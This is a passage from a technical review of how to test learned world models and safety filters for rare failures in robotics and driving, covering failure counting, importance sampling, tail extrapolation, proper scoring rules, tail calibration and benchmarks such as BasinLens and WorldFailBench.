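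The fallback needs separate evidence because it often comes from the same world model. If the model does not represent the van, it may give no warning and also propose a fallback that steers into the van's path. Multiplying separately measured failure rates would then understate the risk. Seo and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system. They propose stopping the robot when even the fallback leads to high disagreement. Stopping is usually safe for an arm beside a Jenga tower but can be dangerous for a car in the fast lane.

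Tests also have to run with the filter in control, because its interventions change what happens next. The Jenga and tomato experiments replayed recorded actions, which cannot respond to an intervention. Cao and Bansal simulated an arm moving a globe past a vase, using a task policy that did respond. UNISafe had the fewest failures when they disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Their own filter finished more tasks but had somewhat more failures.

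A check that measures the hazard directly, such as lidar distance, still needs its own tests, although its errors need not come from the world model's training data. The lidar rule in Wang's arena treated obstacles as stationary and worked when they moved at no more than 0.6 metres per second. The same assumption would be a much larger error in traffic.

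## How accuracy on rare outcomes can be measured

The average loss hardly changes when a model gives a rare crash a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, so developers need other tests. There are several kinds, and a model can pass one and fail another. Some estimate the probability of an event, in reality or in the model. Others measure the distance between predicted and actual outcomes, or check whether the model ranks two options correctly.

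### Counting failures

The probability that $n$ independent trials contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the failure rate. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. After $n$ trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Showing that a car crashes less than once in 10,000 decisions takes about 30,000 decisions without a crash. If one crash occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 decisions.

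A good system can easily fail this test. A car with a true crash rate of 1 in 20,000 decisions, half the permitted rate, will crash at least once in 30,000 decisions, and so fail, 78% of the time. Even at 1 in 100,000, it fails about one time in four.

The trials also have to be independent and representative. A car that makes ten decisions per second makes 30,000 in 50 minutes, but a single drive on a dry afternoon provides almost no evidence about how it performs on ice.

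The same count can test the probability that a world model assigns to a crash. If the model's probability is 1 in 1,000,000 per decision, the chance of at least one crash in 30,000 decisions should be only 3%, so a single crash would be strong evidence against the model. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one crash is 95%.

### Estimating a rare rate from fewer trials

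Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for it. If situation $x$ has probability $f(x)$ in ordinary driving and $g(x)$ in the test, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{crash in trial } i\}.$$

Suppose a van pulls out late in 1 out of 1,000 decisions, 1 in 10 late pull-outs leads to a crash, and nothing else causes crashes. Engineers who stage 1,000 late pull-outs will see about 100 crashes. Weighting each crash by 1/1,000, the probability of a late pull-out, gives an estimated crash rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions, with a standard error of about 9.5% of that value. Engineers would need to observe 1.1 million decisions in ordinary driving to reach the same precision.

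The method assumes that $f$ is known for the tested situations and that $g$ is above zero wherever a crash can happen. If the test includes only late pull-outs, and these cause half of all crashes, the estimate is half the true rate, and the standard error does not reflect the missing half. It is hardly better to include the other causes very rarely. If one of them appears in the test at a hundredth of its natural frequency, each resulting crash has a weight of 100, and a single one among 1,000 trials raises the estimate by 0.1, or 1,000 times the true rate.

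Importance sampling may also be dangerous, even in a test, because it is designed to cause many failures (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*). Engineers can avoid this danger by sampling inside the world model, but they would then be estimating the crash probability in the model, not in the real world. For the faulty model, that estimate would be very precise, at 1 in 1,000,000.

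Extrapolation can estimate a failure rate from trials that contain no failures. It needs a continuous score of how close each trial came to failure, such as how hard a car would have had to brake to avoid a collision. Suppose that a car can brake at up to 8 m/s², and that in a few thousand decisions without a crash, 1 in 100 required braking harder than 4 m/s² and 1 in 1,000 required more than 6. If the logarithm of the probability falls linearly as the required braking increases, 1 decision in 10,000 will require more than 8, so the estimated crash rate is 1 in 10,000 decisions.

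Schwarzer and Niekum list two assumptions behind this method, which Jones and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025. One is that the line stays straight over the whole extrapolated range. A Gaussian tail through the same two points would put the probability of needing more than 8 m/s² at about 1 in 17,000, and a power law at about 1 in 5,100. These estimates are close enough to be useful. For 12 m/s², however, the straight line gives 1 in 1 million, the Gaussian 1 in 27 million and the power law 1 in 51,000. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution avoids assuming the tail's shape, though the estimate can be rough.

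The other assumption is that the sample contains the kinds of situation that cause the worst outcomes. If some crashes follow a sudden camera failure without any near misses first, a line fitted to the near misses will not predict them. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated this problem with a maze in which about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. A test sample of 96 layouts usually includes none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 includes about three.

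The method also underestimated risk on real inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum used user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a language model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, and in one example, chosen for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They propose training the tested system itself so that its worst scores follow the line. In the maze, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. Nobody seems to have tried this training on a world model.

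### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing a model only on the few crashes in the data gives misleading results. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster does best by always predicting one.

They demonstrate this with a simulation. Each outcome is drawn from a Gaussian with variance 2/3 and a mean that varies from case to case, so that outcomes overall follow a standard Gaussian. The perfect forecaster knows the mean in each case and reports it. The unconditional forecaster always reports zero. The extremist also knows the mean but always adds 2.5 to it.

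| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. A large outcome is usually due partly to chance, so the perfect forecast tends to be too low. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer.

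Scoring only recorded crashes likewise favours a model that always predicts a crash. The log score gives that model no penalty but penalises the correct probability of 1 in 10,000 by 9.2 nats. The pre-collision test of driving models guarded against this by including ordinary clips.

Multiplying each score by a weight that depends on the outcome keeps all the data, but the resulting score is no longer proper unless the weight is constant, as *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) notes. Crash weights cause the same distortion in training.

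Evaluators can safely select cases by their forecast. Lerch and colleagues show that an ideal forecast stays unbiased within any group of cases that share the same forecast. For example, an engineer can collect every decision that the model gave a crash probability of about 1 in 1,000,000 and count the crashes. If 100,000 such decisions include ten crashes, the model's probability is clearly too low.

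### Threshold-weighted scores

A proper way to emphasise extremes is to put the weight inside the score. The CRPS compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ with the outcome $y$ at every possible value $x$. The threshold-weighted version multiplies each of these comparisons by a weight:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int w(x)\,\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

The usual choice is $w(x) = 1$ above a threshold $u$ and 0 below it. The score then does not depend on how a forecast divides its probability among values below $u$, but it still penalizes false alarms on days when the outcome is below $u$. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) uses this score to compare a learned ensemble of weather forecasts with a physics-based one.

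*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provides a family of scores for models that output a single value. For these models, the threshold-weighted CRPS reduces to the absolute error after any forecast or outcome below $u$ is raised to $u$. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with the threshold at 1.64, this error averages about 0.9 for the extremist and 0.02 for the other two forecasters. But the best forecast under this score is the median, and the median outcome of a decision with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash is no crash. A deterministic world model can therefore do as well as possible on this score without ever predicting a crash.

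Suppose that a model assigns probability $q$ to a crash, that a crash causes damage one unit above the threshold, and that every other outcome stays below it. The score is then $(1-q)^2$ for a crash and $q^2$ otherwise, and lower is better. The table applies this score to 100,000 decisions with ten crashes.

| Model's crash probability | Total score, crashes only | Total score, all decisions | Crashes predicted | Observed ÷ predicted |
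|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | 9.9980 | 9.9990 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.0000 | 10.0000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Always a crash | 0 | 99,990 | 100,000 | 0.0001 |

Scoring all decisions correctly ranks the alarmist model last. But the model that understates the crash a hundredfold scores only 0.01% worse than the correct one, because the expected penalty, $(q-p)^2$, depends on the absolute error in the probability. The penalty for overstating the crash a hundredfold is 10,000 times the penalty for understating it a hundredfold, whereas for the log score the ratio was 26. Separating the correct model from the one that understates the crash by two standard errors would take about 163,000 decisions with this score, compared with 65,000 for the log score. Threshold weighting removes the reward for exaggeration, but it is poor at detecting when a small probability should be somewhat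 larger.

### Tail calibration

The last column of the table shows the occurrence ratio, which distinguishes all three models. It is one of the two parts of the tail calibration check that Allen and colleagues propose. For a threshold $t$, the ratio is the number of outcomes above $t$ divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding $t$. A ratio above one means that the forecasts understate the risk. With ten crashes, the ratio is uncertain by about a third, so it can detect a hundredfold error but not a 20% error.

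Developers can use this check even if the world model doesn't calculate each probability. They can simulate every recorded decision once and count the crashes. A correct model would produce about ten crashes in 100,000 decisions, and the faulty one would usually produce none.

The other half of the check concerns severity. For each outcome $y$ above $t$, Allen and colleagues compute

$$z = \frac{F(y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)},$$

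the forecast probability that an exceedance would be no larger than the one observed. If the forecast has the right tail, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The earlier forecast of impact force, which replaced a power-law tail with half a Gaussian, gave the right probability of exceeding 21.5, so its occurrence ratio there is exactly one. But it underestimates the probability of much larger forces. Under the true distribution, about 13 in 1,000 exceedances have a $z$ above 0.999, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the forecast were correct. A sample of 100 exceedances has a 72% chance of including at least one such value, rather than 10%, but collecting that many takes about a million recorded impacts.

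A model can also predict extreme outcomes at the right overall frequency but in the wrong cases. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the scale of the outcomes varies from case to case, and the forecaster draws scales from the right distribution but independently of the true ones. The occurrence ratio is one at every threshold, but the severity check fails because extreme outcomes mostly come from cases with a large true scale, where the forecaster's scale is usually ordinary.

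They recommend repeating both checks within groups of similar cases. The earlier model that ignored ice has an overall occurrence ratio of one, but its ratio is 100 on ice and 0.01 on dry road.

A high threshold isolates the tail but leaves few observations, which limits every method here. In reply to Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem on limiting tails, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that the difficulty also arises outside the extremes. If a forecast differs from the truth by a component of weight $\varepsilon$, and $n\varepsilon$ is small for a sample of size $n$, we cannot tell the two apart from the data, whether the question concerns the tail or the variance. They still see value in average scores for questions about a finite range, such as the size of next year's largest flood. That seems right for most engineering purposes, provided the test data reach that range.

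### Searching for the worst predictions

All these checks require extreme outcomes to appear in the data. Developers can instead search for conditions under which the model predicts badly. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called BasinLens and tested it mainly on LeWorldModel, the joint-embedding predictor, in the block-pushing task PushT.

They built a grid of starting positions for the agent, the block and the goal, with five values for each of six coordinates. Removing combinations in which objects were too close together left 12,016 starts. They ran each start in the real simulator with eight random seeds and compared the outcome with the model's prediction, using a small network to extract the objects' positions from the predicted latent. The score was the mean of the four largest errors.

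BasinLens chooses its next start from two pools. For the global pool, a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model, estimates the error at untested starts and the uncertainty of each estimate. The pool contains the starts with the highest combination of estimated error and uncertainty. The local pool contains starts made by changing one coordinate at a time in the four worst starts found so far.

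Each search could test 64 starts, about half a percent of the grid. BasinLens found a start with an error score of at least 1.60 in 54.7% of 64 runs, compared with 40.6% for a search using only the Gaussian process and 10.9% for random search. It clearly beat random search, but its lead over the Gaussian process search could be chance at this threshold ($p = 0.061$), and with 32 tests per run the Gaussian process search was slightly ahead. The highest error score BasinLens found in each run was still significantly higher on average, at 1.572 compared with 1.547 for the Gaussian process search.

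This search partly selects for noise, as a planner's search does, so Shi and colleagues measured the selected starts again. On a smaller grid, 24 selected starts scored an average of 1.311 on 16 new seeds, compared with 1.186 for the simulator's default start. The errors were therefore real. Starts selected by random search averaged 1.292 on the same seeds, so the better search added little on that grid.

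The check on nearby starts gave a stronger result. On a third grid, it covered the eight worst starts and all their valid neighbours one grid step away. The average score was 1.252, compared with 0.608 around middling starts and 0.546 around random ones. Repeating the check with other seeds gave 0.997, 0.653 and 0.648, in the same order. Bad predictions therefore cluster, and an engineer who finds one bad start has reason to test or collect data around it.

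Shi and colleagues also searched four other model families, none of which is an RSSM trained on the ELBO. Their search outperformed its competitors on DINO-WM and, at most search budgets, on JEPA-WM. On Atari games, with the diffusion model DIAMOND and the token-based model IRIS, simpler searches generally did as well or better. Changing one coordinate at a time seems to help most when the coordinates mean different things and interact. However, the models and tasks varied together, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

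BasinLens can easily miss rare failures. It scores each start by CVaR over random seeds, but the "tail" is the worst four of eight seeds in the search and the worst seven of 16 in the follow-up. If the model fails badly at a start in 1 run out of 100, only 8% of eight-seed tests would include such a failure. The method is built to find starts where predictions are often bad, and it doesn't estimate how common those starts are. Random search's success rate suggests that roughly 20 of the 12,016 starts in the grid score above 1.60, but the designers chose that grid, and an agent at work might meet such starts constantly or never.

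A large prediction error need not lead to a bad decision either. In a separate test, a planner chose among the same 24 candidate action sequences either by the world model's predictions or by running the real simulator. The table shows the share of the block's distance to the goal that each version removed, with negative values where the block ended farther away:

| Starts | Ranked by the world model | Ranked by the simulator |
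|---|---|---|
| Highest prediction error | −0.100 | 0.344 |
| Middling | 0.061 | 0.532 |
| Random | 0.045 | 0.373 |

The world model's ranking was much worse than the simulator's in every group of starts. The loss was about as large at starts with middling predictions (0.47) as at those with the worst predictions (0.44). Each group had only four starts, so small differences mean little, but these results show no sign that planning suffers most where predictions are worst.

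### Telling which scene makes a policy fail

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests the order of outcomes more directly, by checking whether a world model correctly predicts which of two nearby scenes makes a robot's policy fail. The policy acts inside the model, which generates the next camera image after each action. The main comparison covers seven such models, including the video generator Cosmos-Predict2.5. It compares complete systems, so it cannot trace errors to a training loss.

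The benchmark's scene pairs come from the RoboTwin simulator, where an object was moved, turned or resized in small steps and the policy was run ten times at each step. The benchmark keeps 60 pairs of neighbouring scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. Those rates were then estimated again with new seeds. The same policy was also run ten times in each world model for each scene. The benchmark records how often the model correctly identifies the harder scene, counting ties as wrong, and how far its predicted change in success rate is from the change measured in the simulator. Repeating the runs in the simulator shows how well a perfect model could do.

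| What changed | Right order, repeated simulator runs | Right order, world models | Error in the change, repeated runs | Error in the change, world models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 49–69% | 0.5 points | 46–59 points |
| Orientation | 95% | 26–59% | 1 point | 49–72 points |
| Size | 100% | 29–76% | 2 points | 50–65 points |

Ctrl-World was the best model on size but had the largest error in the change for orientation. In 95.2% of the 420 comparisons, the model understated how much the success rate changed. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees lowered a policy's real success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

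Part of this understatement may come from how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. The real success rate drops sharply between the two scenes in each pair. A model that predicts an equally sharp drop one step later would show no change between those scenes, and the benchmark would score it as insensitive. The benchmark also has no pairs in which the real rate stays the same, so it cannot penalise a model for predicting a drop where there is none. This is a mild form of the forecaster's dilemma, and adding pairs with an unchanged rate would fix it.

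The benchmark also compares how and when policies fail. Across five policies, DW05's success rates agreed best with the simulator's (correlation 0.60), but its correlation for the stage at which policies failed was only 0.05. Repeated simulator runs reached 0.94 for success rates and 0.90 for failure stage. An engineer using DW05 might choose between policies reasonably well but then try to improve the policy at the wrong stage of the task.

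These failures are common. A policy that succeeds in ten runs out of ten could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, so a policy that crashes once in 10,000 runs would look perfect in both scenes.
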